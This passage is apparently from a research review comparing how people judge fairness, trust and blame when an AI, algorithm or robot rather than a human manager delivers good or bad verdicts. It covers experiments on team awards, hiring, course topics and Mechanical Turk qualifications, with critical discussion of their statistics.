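Averaging over the three gender labels gives a more precise comparison of AI and human managers. Women who lost rated AI managers 0.73 points lower on fairness than human managers, and men who lost rated them 0.50 points lower. Among winners, women rated AI managers 0.31 points higher than human managers, and men rated them 0.32 points lower.

The combined gap among people who lost is about 0.6 points, with a standard error of about 0.3. This is borderline evidence that people take a loss slightly worse from an AI, and allowing for similar answers within teams would weaken it. The verdict made about 1.0 point more difference under an AI for women and 0.2 points more for men. The combined interaction is 0.6 points with a standard error of 0.5, which is compatible with no interaction.

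The experiment was too small to settle the matter. Only one player in three won, so if all 556 participants had been spread evenly, about 93 would have won and 185 lost under each type of decision-maker. The standard error of the interaction would then be

σ × √(1/93 + 1/93 + 1/185 + 1/185) ≈ 0.18σ

where σ is the standard deviation of ratings within groups. An 80% chance of detecting an effect requires it to be about 2.8 standard errors, or half a standard deviation. In these models that is about 1.3 points on the 0 to 10 scale. For comparison, winning rather than losing raised fairness ratings by about 1.7 points on average. An interaction would have had to be nearly as large as the effect of the award itself for this experiment to detect it reliably.

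HKUST (2026) reports that people who miss a promotion are more likely to accept the decision as fair, and less inclined to appeal, when an AI rather than a human made it. In *Less human, less positive*, Lochner, Schmoll and Kaiser (2025) asked 153 workers to imagine a decision about their project. Good news from an AI brought less positive feeling than good news from a human, while negative feelings barely differed.

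### People who thought they had contributed most

The psychologist J. Stacy Adams proposed *equity theory* in the 1960s. According to the theory, people judge a reward by comparing two ratios:

own reward ÷ own contribution, and another person's reward ÷ that person's contribution

Participants in the puzzle experiment earned about £1.80 for 12 minutes, and winners earned £2.30. Suppose a losing player rates her own contribution 8 and the winner's 4. She earned about 23p per point and the winner earned 58p, so she should feel cheated. If she had rated herself 4 and the winner 8, she would have earned 45p per point to the winner's 29p, so by this measure she would have done well even without the award.

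Cui and Yasseri used a simpler measure that subtracts instead of dividing:

contribution = own rating − (teammate 1's rating + teammate 2's rating) ÷ 2

A player who gives herself 8 and her teammates 6 and 4 scores 3. Players gave these ratings before learning whether they had been selected, so disappointment could not have influenced the ratings.

Among people who lost, those who thought they had contributed more rated the manager as less fair. For each extra point of self-rated contribution, women's fairness ratings fell by 0.75 points under a human manager and 0.44 under an AI. Men's fell by 0.38 under a human and 0.44 under an AI. A woman who rated her contribution at 3 would rate a human manager about 2.2 points lower than a woman who thought everyone had contributed equally, and an AI manager about 1.3 points lower. All four slopes are statistically significant, and the slopes for trust,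 competence and willingness to work together again are similar.

Winners' ratings of their own contribution were not significantly related to how fair they considered the award. Equity theory predicts that people who receive too much feel uneasy, so winners who thought they had done little should have rated the award as less fair. The coefficients point weakly in that direction, but the estimates are less precise than those for losers because there were only half as many winners.

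Besides feeling a sense of inequity, players may also have concluded that the manager judged badly. Someone who is sure she was the best player has good reason to think so, as a confident job applicant might after a rejection. The competence ratings support this explanation. Among women passed over by a human manager, they fell by 0.76 points for each point of contribution, almost exactly as much as the fairness ratings did. Players who suspected bad judgment were also right in this experiment, because the award had nothing to do with performance.

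Women who lost and thought everyone had contributed equally rated the AI managers 0.73 points lower than the human managers. But ratings of the human managers fell faster as women's opinion of their own contribution rose. The two lines cross at a contribution score of about 2.4, above which women rated the human managers lower. The difference between the women's slopes is about twice its standard error, and men show no such pattern, so the difference could be due to chance.

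Dong and colleagues found something similar with functioning managers in their Minecraft experiment. Workers rated themselves as beginner, intermediate or advanced before starting, and the manager rated them on the same scale after each attempt. Under human managers, workers rated their treatment as much fairer when the manager's rating matched or exceeded their self-rating. Under the AI that applied fixed rules, a matching or higher rating raised fairness ratings by less than half as much. Workers under this AI were paid much less than workers under human managers but rated their treatment as equally fair.

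Part of this difference may come from who received which evaluation. The rule-based AI rated 88% of attempts intermediate and almost none advanced, so the people it rated above their own estimate were nearly all self-described beginners. Human managers also rated many self-described intermediates as advanced, and those people may react differently to praise.

Results from a second AI in the same experiment show that the label "AI" alone was not enough to produce the effect. This AI had learned from crowdworkers' ratings of gameplay videos, and it cut pay by 60% compared with human managers. Workers under both AIs saw a robot avatar and the same message that their manager was an AI program, but they rated the second AI less fair than a human manager, and their motivation fell. The harsher pay cuts or some difference in how the two systems judged workers may explain this. Employers therefore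 cannot safely conclude from the first AI's results that staff will tolerate low ratings from any machine.

### Pronouns, descriptions and faces

*Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (Han, Cui and Yasseri, 2026) reports two larger, preregistered experiments that used the robber puzzle again. Every team now had an AI manager, so neither experiment can show whether people react differently to AI and human managers. In the first, 1,157 participants read a short description of the manager before the verdict. Some read about a highly competent manager that solved problems well, defended its ideas and took the initiative. Others read about a less competent one that struggled with complex problems, gave in when challenged and preferred guidance. The text called the manager "she", "he" or simply "the manager". The award was again random.

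In the new experiment, the AI's gender label had no significant effect on any of the six ratings, which now included suitability as a leader and as a teammate. This is strong evidence against a large effect of the pronouns. Among people who were passed over, fairness ratings hardly differed between the labels (p = 0.94). There were about 260 such people per label, compared with about 54 in the original experiment, so the new experiment would almost certainly have detected gaps between female and male AI as large as the original ones, which were about 0.6 to 0.8 standard deviations.

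Han and colleagues suggest that text alone often fails to evoke gender stereotypes. That does not explain the earlier result, since the original experiment also relied on labels. The instructions may matter more, because participants in the original experiment read that the AI had learned from one gender only, whereas those in the follow-up saw only pronouns. The first finding may also have been mostly chance, since it was based on so few people. Labels have made a difference elsewhere. LMU's *Humans bring gender bias to interactions with AI* (2025) describes a study of over 400 people in which participants exploited female-labelled AI and distrusted male-labelled AI, much as they did human partners with the same labels. However, those AIs were partners and had no authority to judge anyone.

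The description of competence had a small effect, raising ratings of leadership by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Winning the award raised the six ratings by about half a standard deviation or slightly more. Han and colleagues conclude that a competent image softens bad news, because the description significantly affected all six ratings among people who lost but only leadership among people who won. Data Colada warns against this kind of inference. The losing group was twice as large, so an effect of the same size was more likely to reach significance there, and no interaction was significant when everyone was analyzed together. The experiment supports a modest benefit from seeming competent, but it does not establish that the benefit is greater after bad news.

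The second experiment, with 1,348 participants, used faces instead of text. The researchers made the faces by showing 152 people pairs of blurred variations on one face and asking which looked more like, for example, a highly competent woman. They then averaged the chosen images into a composite face for each combination of gender and competence. This method, called *reverse correlation*, shows what people picture when they think of a category. Another 226 people confirmed that the faces differed in apparent femininity and competence.

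Participants rated managers who looked feminine to them as more trustworthy and more competent than those who looked masculine, the opposite of the original finding. The difference appeared mainly among people who had won, although again no interaction was significant. It was also much smaller than the effect of the award.

The researchers grouped managers by how feminine or masculine each participant said the face looked, rather than by the face they had assigned, because participants often disagreed about which faces looked male or female. Participants answered this question after the verdict, just before they rated the manager. Someone who liked the manager might have seen the same face as softer and more feminine, in which case the appearance did not cause the higher rating. Comparing the assigned faces would avoid this problem, because the researchers assigned them at random.

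### Retaliating against a robot supervisor

Dong and colleagues suspect that a low rating from an AI hurts less because people do not think the AI means anything by it, but they did not test this explanation. If it is right, a machine that seems capable of intentions should provoke more anger when it delivers bad news. Yam, Goh and colleagues (2022) tested this idea with a physical robot in *When your boss is a robot*.

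The researchers recruited 179 undergraduates at a large Asian university. Each student sat beside someone who posed as another participant but worked for the researchers. A robot introduced itself as their leader and gave them a quiz about the rules of football and then a passing game, supposedly in competition with a rival university. For half the students, the robot had an animated face, called itself Paul and spoke with an American accent. For the others, it had a blank screen, a mechanical voice and the name Robot 17,541.

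Every student received the same scripted criticism. After the quiz, the robot announced that the student had scored far below average and that the partner would have to make up for it. After the game, it told the student that fewer than 3% of participants did that badly on both tasks. Students then filled out a questionnaire about whether the robot had been abusive, for example by ridiculing them.

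To measure retaliation, the researchers gave each student a knob connected to the robot by a wire. They told the students that a working robot uses a lot of electricity and that turning the knob would divert power from it. At the highest setting, 7, the robot would fall into a state "like a coma". The average setting was 3.86.

The humanlike version led students to rate robots higher on *agency*, the ability to think, plan and act. Ratings averaged 5.41 out of 7, compared with 4.92 for the mechanical version. Students who gave higher agency ratings saw the criticism as more abusive, and those who saw more abuse turned the knob further. Yam and colleagues estimated that, through these links, the humanlike version raised the setting on the 7-point knob by 0.08 points. They concluded that people are more spiteful towards robot supervisors that seem more human.

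The direct comparison does not support that conclusion. Students were randomly assigned to the humanlike or the mechanical robot, and the correlation between robot type and knob setting was 0.01. That corresponds to a difference of about 0.03 points in the setting, plus or minus about half a point. The correlation between robot type and perceived abuse was −0.01. In a second experiment, 164 students watched the robot criticise their partner instead, and the correlation between robot type and knob setting was 0.07, also not significant.

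The indirect effect depends on comparisons that the researchers did not randomise. A student who tends to agree with questionnaire statements would score high on both agency and abuse, whatever the robot looked like. The agency questions were also about robots in general, not the one in the room. The correlations fit the idea that people who credit robots with minds take criticism from them more personally, but giving a robot a face and a name did not measurably increase retaliation.

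The knob settings are also hard to interpret. Nobody received praise or neutral feedback, so the experiments cannot show how far people would have turned the knob without provocation. Some students may have wanted to save electricity. Anger probably played some part, since students who saw more abuse chose higher settings (a correlation of 0.34).

A pilot experiment reported in a footnote gives the theory better support. Yam and colleagues had 296 online participants complete two tasks and then receive negative feedback by video from a man, the humanlike robot or the mechanical robot. On average, participants rated the feedback as less abusive when it came from the mechanical robot (3.68 on a 7-point scale) than from the humanlike robot (4.13) or the man (4.37). The difference between the two robots was significant, but the difference between the humanlike robot and the man was not. The pilot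 tested only video feedback and did not measure retaliation.

*When algorithmic managers fail to fulfill their promises* (Fousiani, Cremer and colleagues, 2026) concludes that people react less negatively to an algorithmic manager's broken promises when it has humanlike traits. In its two vignette experiments, 258 and 248 employees read about an algorithmic manager that broke either a transactional promise or a relational one. Transactional promises usually concern things like pay, and relational ones concern support and loyalty. In the second experiment, participants who saw the algorithm as more rigid also rated the outcome as less fair.

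The two sets of results may be compatible. An insult seems worse if the speaker meant it, so harsh criticism seems less insulting from a machine without intentions. After a broken promise, an employee may want a manager who can understand the problem and make an exception, which a rigid machine is unlikely to do. The methods also differ, since the employees only imagined their manager while the students sat in front of theirs. Fousiani and colleagues also warn that encouraging employees to treat an algorithm as a person could obscure who is accountable for its decisions.

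## Whether the verdict matters more than who gave it

Researchers have also varied the verdict and whether a human or an algorithm gives it, in university courses, online labour markets and imaginary job applications, and their findings conflict. In some experiments, people's ratings depend on the verdict and hardly at all on who gave it. In others, people rate an algorithm as less fair than a human even when it selects them, and in one they rate an AI as fairer.

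### Course topics and Bayes factors

Esch and colleagues found that students' fairness ratings barely differed between topics said to be assigned by an AI and topics said to be assigned by the lecturer. The students received real topics for presentations or projects, then rated the fairness of the allocation from 1 to 5. Ratings averaged 3.71 in courses where the lecturer said an AI had assigned the topics and 3.78 in courses where the lecturer said they had done it themselves. The researchers had expected students to prefer the lecturer, especially if they disliked their topic.

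Like Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, Esch and colleagues calculated Bayes factors, which, unlike an ordinary significance test, can count in favour of "no effect":

Bayes factor = probability of the data if there is an effect ÷ probability of the data if there is none

The Bayes factor for the decision-maker's effect on fairness was 0.19, meaning the data were about five times as likely if the label made no difference as if it did. The Bayes factor for the interaction between decision-maker and outcome was 0.09, meaning the data were about 11 times as likely if there was no interaction. The researchers treated a Bayes factor below one third or above 3 as conclusive, and they kept collecting data until the results for the decision-maker met that standard.

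That is a fairly lenient standard. Someone who starts out 75% sure that the label matters has prior odds of 3 to 1. Multiplying these by the Bayes factor gives new odds of 3 × 0.19 = 0.57 to 1, so this person should still think there is a 36% chance that it matters. The evidence on trust is even weaker. Students trusted the lecturer 0.23 points more than the AI, with a Bayes factor of 0.27.

The Bayes factor for outcome favourability was 4.79 × 10⁴², so the relationship between how favourable students found their topic and how fair they found the allocation is almost certainly real. The Bayes factor does not directly measure the strength of that relationship, but a standard approximation converts it to a correlation of just under 0.7. Because the Bayes factor also depends on sample size, the same correlation among only 100 students would have given a value of about 10¹².

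Students rated favourability themselves, so their mood could account for some of this correlation. If mood explained all of it, favourability should have correlated about equally with every kind of fairness. By the same approximation, it correlated at about 0.7 with distributive fairness and under 0.4 with informational fairness, so students' views of the topic itself probably played a part. Some of the correlation with distributive fairness may still come from the similarity of the questions, since asking whether a result was good for you is close to asking whether you got what you deserved.

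### A random pass or fail

Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, randomised the verdict. In early 2019 they told 579 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk that the site was trying out an algorithm to decide who earned a "Masters" qualification, which gives access to exclusive and often better-paid tasks. Each worker submitted an ID number, supposedly so the algorithm could examine their record, and was then told that they had passed or failed.

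Before the verdict, workers saw a table of the algorithm's error rates. Half saw rates close to 6.4% for every group. The other half saw a biased algorithm, with error rates of 2.6% for men and 10.7% for women. By race, its error rates were 0.7% for white workers and at least 5.8% for every other group.

Failing lowered fairness ratings by 1.03 points on a seven-point scale, while seeing the biased table lowered them by 0.40. By these estimates, workers who passed under the biased algorithm rated it about 0.6 points fairer than workers who failed under the even-handed one.

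About three-quarters of participants expected to pass, so many of those who failed had reason to suspect a mistake. But failing also lowered ratings among people who had expected to fail. The algorithm's decision matched their prediction, so their lower ratings are harder to explain as a judgment that it was inaccurate. Perhaps some of them expected to fail because they already distrusted it.

The experiment had no human judge, so it cannot show whether the verdict matters more than who gives it. A valuable qualification outweighed one table of error rates, but a wider gap in error rates between groups, or a less valuable qualification, might have reversed the result. Any claim that one influence is stronger than another needs the same caution, because the result depends on how much of each the researchers applied.

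### Less fair even with good news

For the job applicants studied by Lavanchy, Reichert and colleagues (2023), in *Applicants' Fairness Perceptions of Algorithm-driven Hiring Procedures*, the judge mattered more than the verdict. In one of their four experiments, 272 Mechanical Turk workers imagined applying to a fictional drinks company. They read an email that shortlisted or rejected them, then learned whether the hiring manager or a computer program had screened the applications. These are their average ratings of the process, from 0 (extremely unfair) to 10 (extremely fair):

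| | Shortlisted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring manager | 7.30 | 5.83 |
| Computer program | 5.11 | 2.60 |

On average, a good verdict raised ratings by 2.0 points, and using the program lowered them by 2.7. People whom the program shortlisted did not rate the process as any fairer than people whom the manager rejected did. The verdict changed ratings by 1.0 point more when the program gave it, but the evidence for this difference is weak (p = 0.095).

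The wording of the scenario probably made the program look worse. In the email, the company claimed to have screened the application "with great attention". Participants in the program condition then learned that software had scanned every application and that the hiring manager had not intervened. They may have objected to the misleading email as well as to being judged by software. Rejected participants also read that the news devastated them and that they couldn't believe it, given their qualifications.

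The email cannot explain the whole gap, because the gap also appeared in another experiment, where 249 people read only how the company would screen applications. They rated the hiring manager 7.95 on average and the program 3.79. In each of the four experiments, the researchers excluded 33% to 40% of participants for failing attention checks, though including them gave similar results.

Lavanchy and colleagues suggest that applicants want a recruiter to notice what is unusual about them, and that they doubt an algorithm can. Researchers call this concern *uniqueness neglect*, and earlier work found it among patients considering medical AI. One rejected participant complained that a program might miss something on the résumé that would have helped them get the job.

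To test the explanation, the researchers asked 282 people whether the manager or program could identify their unique characteristics. Differences in the answers accounted statistically for 48% of the fairness gap, or 31% by a more cautious method. It is unclear which causes which, because someone who dislikes algorithms for another reason may also say they overlook people's unique characteristics.

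The fourth experiment changed the belief directly. Half of the 270 participants read that the manager had been trained, or that the program was able, to understand the nuances of a résumé. This narrowed the gap between manager and program from 3.9 points to 2.8, but more than half of the narrowing came from lower ratings for the manager. The program's rating rose only from about 4.3 to 4.8. The description said the manager used data on existing employees to improve the screening, which may have made the manager sound more like software. Doubts about uniqueness probably explain part of the aversion, but reassuring people did little to raise the program's rating.

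### Fairer from an AI

Choung and colleagues (2023), in *When AI is Perceived to Be Fairer than a Human*, also varied the judge and the verdict in a job application, but got the opposite result. Participants rated an AI's decisions about a job seeker's suitability for a position as fairer, more competent, more trustworthy and more useful than a human's. They also reacted more negatively to a verdict of "unsuitable" when a human gave it than when the AI did.

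Participants also thought that the AI was more sensitive than a human to candidates' qualifications, including the qualitative ones, but Lavanchy's participants doubted that an AI had this ability. In both experiments, then, people called a judge fair if they thought it could recognize a candidate's qualifications.

### Trust after a rejection by an algorithm

The experiments also produced conflicting results about bad news. In Lavanchy's experiment, rejecting people lowered their opinion of the program more than their opinion of the manager, while Choung's participants judged the human more harshly. *Four essays on reactions to algorithmic decision-making and their boundary conditions*, Moritz's 2025 dissertation at the University of Düsseldorf, tested whether people trust an algorithm less after it rejects them.

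In the experiment, 483 working people in Germany took an online assessment for a trainee post at an invented company. They completed 24 tasks, such as continuing a sequence of numbers, and received chat messages about their performance. At the end they were told that they had been accepted or rejected by a human resources manager, by an algorithm, or by a manager after an algorithm had guided them through the tasks. The feedback and the verdict were random, and no algorithm evaluated anyone.

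Rejected participants trusted the algorithm significantly less than the manager, by about 0.36 standard deviations. Among accepted participants, the gap was about 0.15 and not significant. The two gaps did not differ significantly (p = 0.35), so Moritz was cautious about concluding that the verdict changes how people react to an algorithm.

Trust depended more on the verdict than on who gave it. Accepted participants reported about half a standard deviation more trust than rejected ones, while replacing the manager with the algorithm lowered trust by about a quarter of a standard deviation on average.

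People who solved more tasks trusted their judge less. Moritz suggests that strong candidates are more critical of selection procedures. Another possible explanation is that the feedback was random. Half of the messages were negative however well someone did, so the best performers were the most likely to notice that the criticism was undeserved.

### Comparing the effects

The experiments used different scales, so the table below gives their approximate effects in standard deviations. Minus signs mean lower ratings for the AI or algorithm. Moritz measured trust rather than fairness.

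| Experiment | Good verdict instead of bad | AI instead of human | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lavanchy and colleagues | 0.8 | −1.1 | Imaginary job application |
| Wang and colleagues | 0.7 | No human judge | Supposedly real qualification |
| Moritz | 0.5 | −0.2 | Simulated assessment |
| Esch and colleagues | Not randomised | −0.1 | Real course topic |

The verdict had a similar effect wherever researchers randomised it, and winning the award in Cui and Yasseri's team experiment had an effect of about the same size. The effect of the judge varied much more, from almost nothing to more than one standard deviation, and in Choung's experiment it favoured the AI. Whether the verdict matters more than the judge therefore depends mostly on how much people in a given setting care whether the judge is a human or an AI.

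A meta-analysis in Moritz's dissertation shows that the larger effects are unusual. It covers 73 samples and 24,578 people reacting to algorithms in human resources. On average, people rated decisions as less fair when an algorithm made them, by about a quarter of a standard deviation (a correlation of −0.13). The gap was almost seven times as large when Lavanchy's participants read only how the company would screen applications.

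The results in the meta-analysis also varied far more than chance would explain. If the true correlations follow a bell curve with the average and spread that Moritz estimated, about three in ten would favour the algorithm. Choung's finding is thus in the minority but not rare.

### Mechanical tasks and human skills

One possible reason for the variation is the kind of task. Lee, in *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions* (2018), divided managers' decisions into those that need mechanical skills, such as processing data, and those that need human skills, such as intuition or understanding emotion. In September 2016, 228 Mechanical Turk workers each read about one decision affecting somebody else. Their average fairness ratings, from 1 to 7, were:

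| Decision | Human | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning maintenance work | 6.21 | 5.90 |
| Scheduling a café shift | 3.96 | 3.61 |
| Choosing applicants to interview | 5.78 | 4.20 |
| Evaluating calls with customers | 6.11 | 3.39 |

The difference between human and algorithm was not significant for the first two decisions, which were mechanical, but it was large for the other two, which required human skills. Participants said that an algorithm would judge by keywords, lacked intuition and could not understand how people talk to one another. They tended to call the manager's decision fair because making it was the manager's job. Lee had predicted the opposite, that people would find algorithms fairer at tasks requiring human skills because a human has more room for bias there.

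Lee did not tell participants in any scenario whether the applicant or employee had done well, so the study could not compare the effect of the verdict with the effect of who gave it. The café scenario comes closest to bad news, since the employee had to come in at a few hours' notice. Participants thought that was unfair regardless of who had decided it.

The division between tasks fits several of the other results. Esch's students did not mind an AI matching them to topics from their ranked preferences, which is a mechanical task. The online workers in Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan's experiment also did not mind software checking whether they had filled in a questionnaire carefully. Lavanchy's participants objected strongly, and they were considering almost the same task as Lee's job applicants. Moritz's assessment had right and wrong answers but ended in a hiring decision, and the gap there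 was small.

Choung's result does not fit Lee's categories, because judging whether someone suits a job should need human skills. But those categories depend on what people believe. In a pilot survey, Lee asked 21 people whether algorithms or managers would do each task better, and their answers matched the categories. If Choung's participants thought an AI was better at judging candidates, they did not see hiring as a task for humans, and Lee's theory can still explain the result. In that case, though, the task alone cannot predict how people will react, and researchers would have to ask participants whether they think an AI or a person does it better.

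Moritz's meta-analysis found no significant difference between interviews (−0.17), screening (−0.15) and career development (−0.18). This is weak evidence against Lee's theory, because Moritz counted screening as the more mechanical task, whereas Lee had used résumé reading as an example of human skill. The comparison may therefore have included no task that participants saw as mechanical. Moritz also suspects that the tasks were too similar.

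### Higher stakes or an imaginary judge

People might care more about who judges them when more depends on the verdict. The judge's identity had the largest effects in experiments about jobs, but those jobs were imaginary. Esch's students received real seminar topics, which mattered for only one semester. Wang's workers believed that a valuable qualification was at stake, but the experiment had no human judge for comparison. None of these experiments compares human and AI judges when something valuable is really at stake, so they can't separate the effect of high stakes from the effect of imagining them.

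Whether people imagined the decision or experienced it may matter more. The gap between reactions to humans and to algorithms exceeded one standard deviation when people read about a hiring process, but was at most a quarter of a standard deviation when they took a test or received a topic. People who only read a scenario know little about the process except who decided, so they may rely on their general opinion of algorithms, which could be poor, as among Lavanchy's participants, or good, as among Choung's. This could explain why hypothetical scenarios can produce large effects in either direction. People who have just taken a test can also consider the questions and their own answers.

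### Oneself or somebody else

Being judged affects a person's pride and prospects, so it should influence their ratings more than seeing a stranger judged. It is less obvious that it should change their opinion of the judge. Lee deliberately asked about other people, because participants are then less likely to give answers that make them look good. Choung and colleagues also asked about a job seeker, yet their participants preferred the AI and Lee's preferred the human. Lavanchy's participants imagined their own applications and agreed with Lee's, so whether the verdict is on the participant or someone else doesn't explain why the results conflict.

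The meta-analysis points the same way. Moritz compared situations where a decision had a high personal impact, such as applying for a job, with low-impact ones. The average correlation was −0.14 for high-impact situations and −0.10 for low-impact ones, which was not a significant difference. A better test would give everyone the same verdict from the same judge, and randomly vary whether the candidate in the scenario is "you" or "Alex".

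### Whether attitudes have changed

Lee collected data in 2016, when most people had little experience of AI. Lavanchy and colleagues published their paper six weeks after ChatGPT's release, so their participants had almost certainly not used it. Choung's paper appeared in October 2023, and Esch's students took part from the summer of 2023 onwards. Listed in this order, the results suggest that people have become more willing to be judged by an AI.

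The experiments differed in too many other ways for us to settle the question from their dates. Lee and Lavanchy studied Americans' reactions to a "computer algorithm" or "computer program" that screened job applicants, while Esch studied German students' reactions to an "AI" that matched preferences. The change in terms may not be important, since Moritz found no significant difference between studies that used the terms AI, algorithms or automation, but the change in task probably is.

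Research in universities also contradicts the idea that people steadily become more accepting of AI evaluation as they grow familiar with it. According to Esch and colleagues, a 2020 study by Marcinkowski and colleagues found that students considered algorithmic admissions fairer than decisions by a human committee. In 2025, Jones-Jang and colleagues found that students rated professors as fairer graders than AI. The earlier result was more favourable to AI, although admissions and grading are different tasks.

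Researchers could measure the change by repeating an old experiment word for word. Lee's survey would be cheap to repeat, because participants took about six minutes and received $1 each. If new participants rated the algorithm and the manager equally on hiring, but still disagreed with Choung's participants about whether an AI can recognise a good candidate, that would mean familiarity had made algorithms more acceptable without making them seem more perceptive.

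## How people explain the verdict to themselves

Two people turned down for the same job may explain it differently, one deciding that her application was weak and the other that nobody read his properly. The cause a person assigns to a verdict is called an *attribution*. It is *internal* if the cause lies in the person, such as ability or effort, and *external* if it lies elsewhere, such as bad luck or a careless judge. The psychologist Fritz Heider laid the foundations of *attribution theory* in 1958, arguing that ordinary people look for the causes of events much as scientists do.

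How people explain a verdict affects how they rate the judge. If an employee who is passed over for promotion thinks her record was too thin, she thinks less of herself and has little reason to resent the judge. If she thinks the judge overlooked her best work, she thinks less of the judge instead. An AI judge could make some of these explanations seem more plausible than others.

People tend to credit themselves for their successes and blame their failures on something else, which is called *self-serving attribution*. Harold Kelley described a related habit, *discounting*, in which people give one cause less weight when they can think of another. For example, an applicant who suspects the recruiter of prejudice need not conclude that she was unqualified. Recruitment researchers have developed these ideas into *applicant attribution-reaction theory*. *High expectations, higher stakes* applied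 this theory to how people's views of an employer change after a rejection letter.

### Taking credit for good news

*Thumbs Up or Down* (Yalcin, Lim and colleagues, 2022) used attributions to explain how customers react to decisions by algorithms. In its ten studies, people learned that a company had accepted or rejected them, for example for a loan or a membership. The researchers told them at random that an algorithm or an employee had decided, then asked what they thought of the company. Accepted people thought less well of the company if an algorithm had decided than if an employee had. This difference was smaller among rejected people.

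The studies suggest that letting an algorithm decide harms a company's reputation mainly when the news is good. Managers had predicted otherwise. Stefano Puntoni, one of the researchers, told Wharton that companies often hesitate to use algorithms for decisions because they worry about customers who get bad news. For its own reputation, a company would do better to automate its rejections and have staff write to the people it accepts than to do the reverse.

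Yalcin and her co-authors argue that people find it easier to take credit for an acceptance when a human grants it. An employee's approval suggests that the applicant is special, whereas an algorithm's approval, as Yalcin told Rotterdam School of Management (2022), reduces the applicant to a number. After a rejection, people want to protect their self-worth, and they can blame either the employee or the algorithm. A rejected borrower might call the employee biased or say that the algorithm ignored her circumstances.

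Puntoni finds the result about acceptances ironic. Participants did not seem to treat an algorithm's approval as better evidence of merit than a human's, even though people expect algorithms to be more objective.

In one study, participants applied to a country club and were all accepted. They learned that the reviewer was a robot, a person named Sam, or an algorithm that appeared as a cartoon man or woman named Sam. People liked the club about as much when the cartoon accepted them as when the person did, but less when the robot did. This fits the attribution account, although people may instead have found a cartoon friendlier than a robot. The club rejected nobody, so the study cannot show whether a name and a face help only with good news.

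In another of the ten studies, telling accepted customers that a person monitored the algorithm did not remove the gap. In yet another, the company did not say who had decided, and people assumed that a human had. Applicants may therefore react differently to an algorithm only when the company discloses that it used one.

The evidence from other settings is mixed. When Lochner's workers imagined decisions about their projects, the AI also compared worse with a human mainly when the decision was favorable. But in Lavanchy's and Moritz's hiring experiments, the gap between human and algorithm was larger among rejected people, though not significantly so in either. Yalcin's participants were customers rating a company, which may matter because a job applicant has more reason to care whether the judge understood her work.

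### Blaming oneself for bad news

In *"Why Always Me?"*, a study of rejected online job applications, Arlinghaus, Schedler and Maier (2025) found that people blamed themselves to different degrees after rejection by a human and by an algorithm. Self-blame should be equal if people find it equally easy to blame either one for the rejection. The study, summarised in Universität Bielefeld's *Artikel zum Grübeln und Selbstvorwürfen nach menschlicher statt algorithmischer Ablehnung bei Bewerbungen* (2026), measured emotions straight after the rejection and several ways of coping with it, including *rumination* (going over the event again and again) and *positive reappraisal* (looking for something good in it). The differences below are in standard deviations, and a minus sign means a lower score after rejection by an algorithm.

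| Reaction | Difference (d) | p |
|---|---|---|
| Rumination | −0.51 | 0.004 |
| Self-blame | −0.46 | 0.009 |
| Negative emotions | −0.33 | 0.070 |
| Positive emotions | −0.22 | 0.201 |
| Positive reappraisal | −0.17 | 0.311 |

The researchers conclude that rejection by a human feels no worse at first than rejection by an AI, but may do more lasting harm because of how people cope with it. Only part of this is well supported. If the two groups were equal in size, the effect sizes and p-values imply a sample of about 130 people, so each difference has a standard error of about 0.18 standard deviations. The estimated difference in negative emotions is a third of a standard deviation, in the same direction as the difference in rumination. It was not statistically significant, but it is not clearly smaller than the other differences, so rejection by a human may well have felt worse from the start.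 The warning about lasting harm is also an inference from how people coped.

Applicants' explanations suggest where the self-blame came from. Those rejected by an algorithm more often said that they had not matched some impersonal criterion, for example because they would suit a different task better. Those rejected by a human more often thought that they had sent a weak application or were worse than the other candidates. Both kinds of explanation are partly about the applicant, so calling them internal or external misses an important difference, which is that being unsuited to a job hurts less than being bad at it.

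These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people can easily blame a rejection on something other than themselves, whoever decides. But they do not refute Yalcin's findings, because Yalcin asked people about the company, while participants in the Universität Bielefeld study answered questions about themselves. An applicant can think badly of both the company and herself. A loan refusal may also be easier to dismiss than a job rejection, which looks more like a judgement of ability.

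People seem to explain exclusion by robots in a similar way. In *Who Ignores You Matters*, Arlinghaus, Mambilla and Maier had 117 participants consider a factory setting in which a human, a humanoid robot or an industrial robot included or ignored them. Exclusion threatened their psychological needs. According to Universität Bielefeld, participants took a human's exclusion personally, such as by seeing it as a sign of dislike, but attributed a robot's to a mechanical or programming problem. Job rejection differs because it involves judging an application, and software that rejects a candidate is usually working as intended.

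Blaming an external cause for a rejection does not always protect a person's self-image, especially if the same cause will block the next application too. In *AI-Mediated Hiring and the Job Search of Blind and Low-Vision Individuals* (2026), participants described instant, invisible rejections, and one called the process "very dystopian". They blamed rigid software and thought a human recruiter might overlook a formatting problem or recognise relevant experience that lacked the right keywords. The rejections still undermined their self-worth and professional identity. Without a comparison group rejected by humans, we can't tell whether human rejections would have hurt these job seekers more or less.

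Who sees the rejection may also matter. *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences* (2026) proposes letting researchers authorise an AI in advance to reject their manuscripts without any editor or reviewer finding out. The paper suggests that a rejection nobody witnesses may cause less shame, but reports no known direct evidence for this. The closest evidence comes from the study that found lower self-blame after algorithmic rejection, but that study varied who made the judgment, not who saw the rejection.

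### A simpler explanation of both results

The pattern in Yalcin's data could arise without any self-serving bias. Suppose an applicant thinks there is a 50% chance that she is a strong candidate. If a judge who is right 80% of the time accepts her, she should raise her estimate to 80%, and if the judge rejects her, she should lower it to 20%. If the judge is right only 65% of the time, she should raise it to 65% or lower it to 35%. A less accurate judge's verdict should therefore change her view of herself less, whether it is good or bad. Applicants who doubt that an algorithm can detect what is unusual about them, as Lavanchy's participants did, have reason to treat it as the less accurate judge.

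Now suppose that people also dislike having software decide about them, whatever it decides, and that this lowers their rating of the company by half a point. The algorithm's weaker signal lowers the rating by another half point after an acceptance, but raises it by half a point after a rejection because the news hurts less. Accepted people would then rate the company 1 point lower if an algorithm rather than a human had decided, and rejected people would rate it the same either way. Yalcin and her co-authors explain this pattern by people's readiness to blame any judge.

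The numbers are invented, but the two explanations lead to different predictions about self-blame. If people treat an algorithm's verdict as weaker evidence about themselves, they should blame themselves less when it rejects them than when a person does, as the Bielefeld applicants did. If they can shift the blame equally well to an algorithm or a person, they should blame themselves the same amount in both cases. The second explanation needs a reason why people would dislike having an algorithm decide even when it accepts them.

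### What an algorithmic boss implies about a person's status

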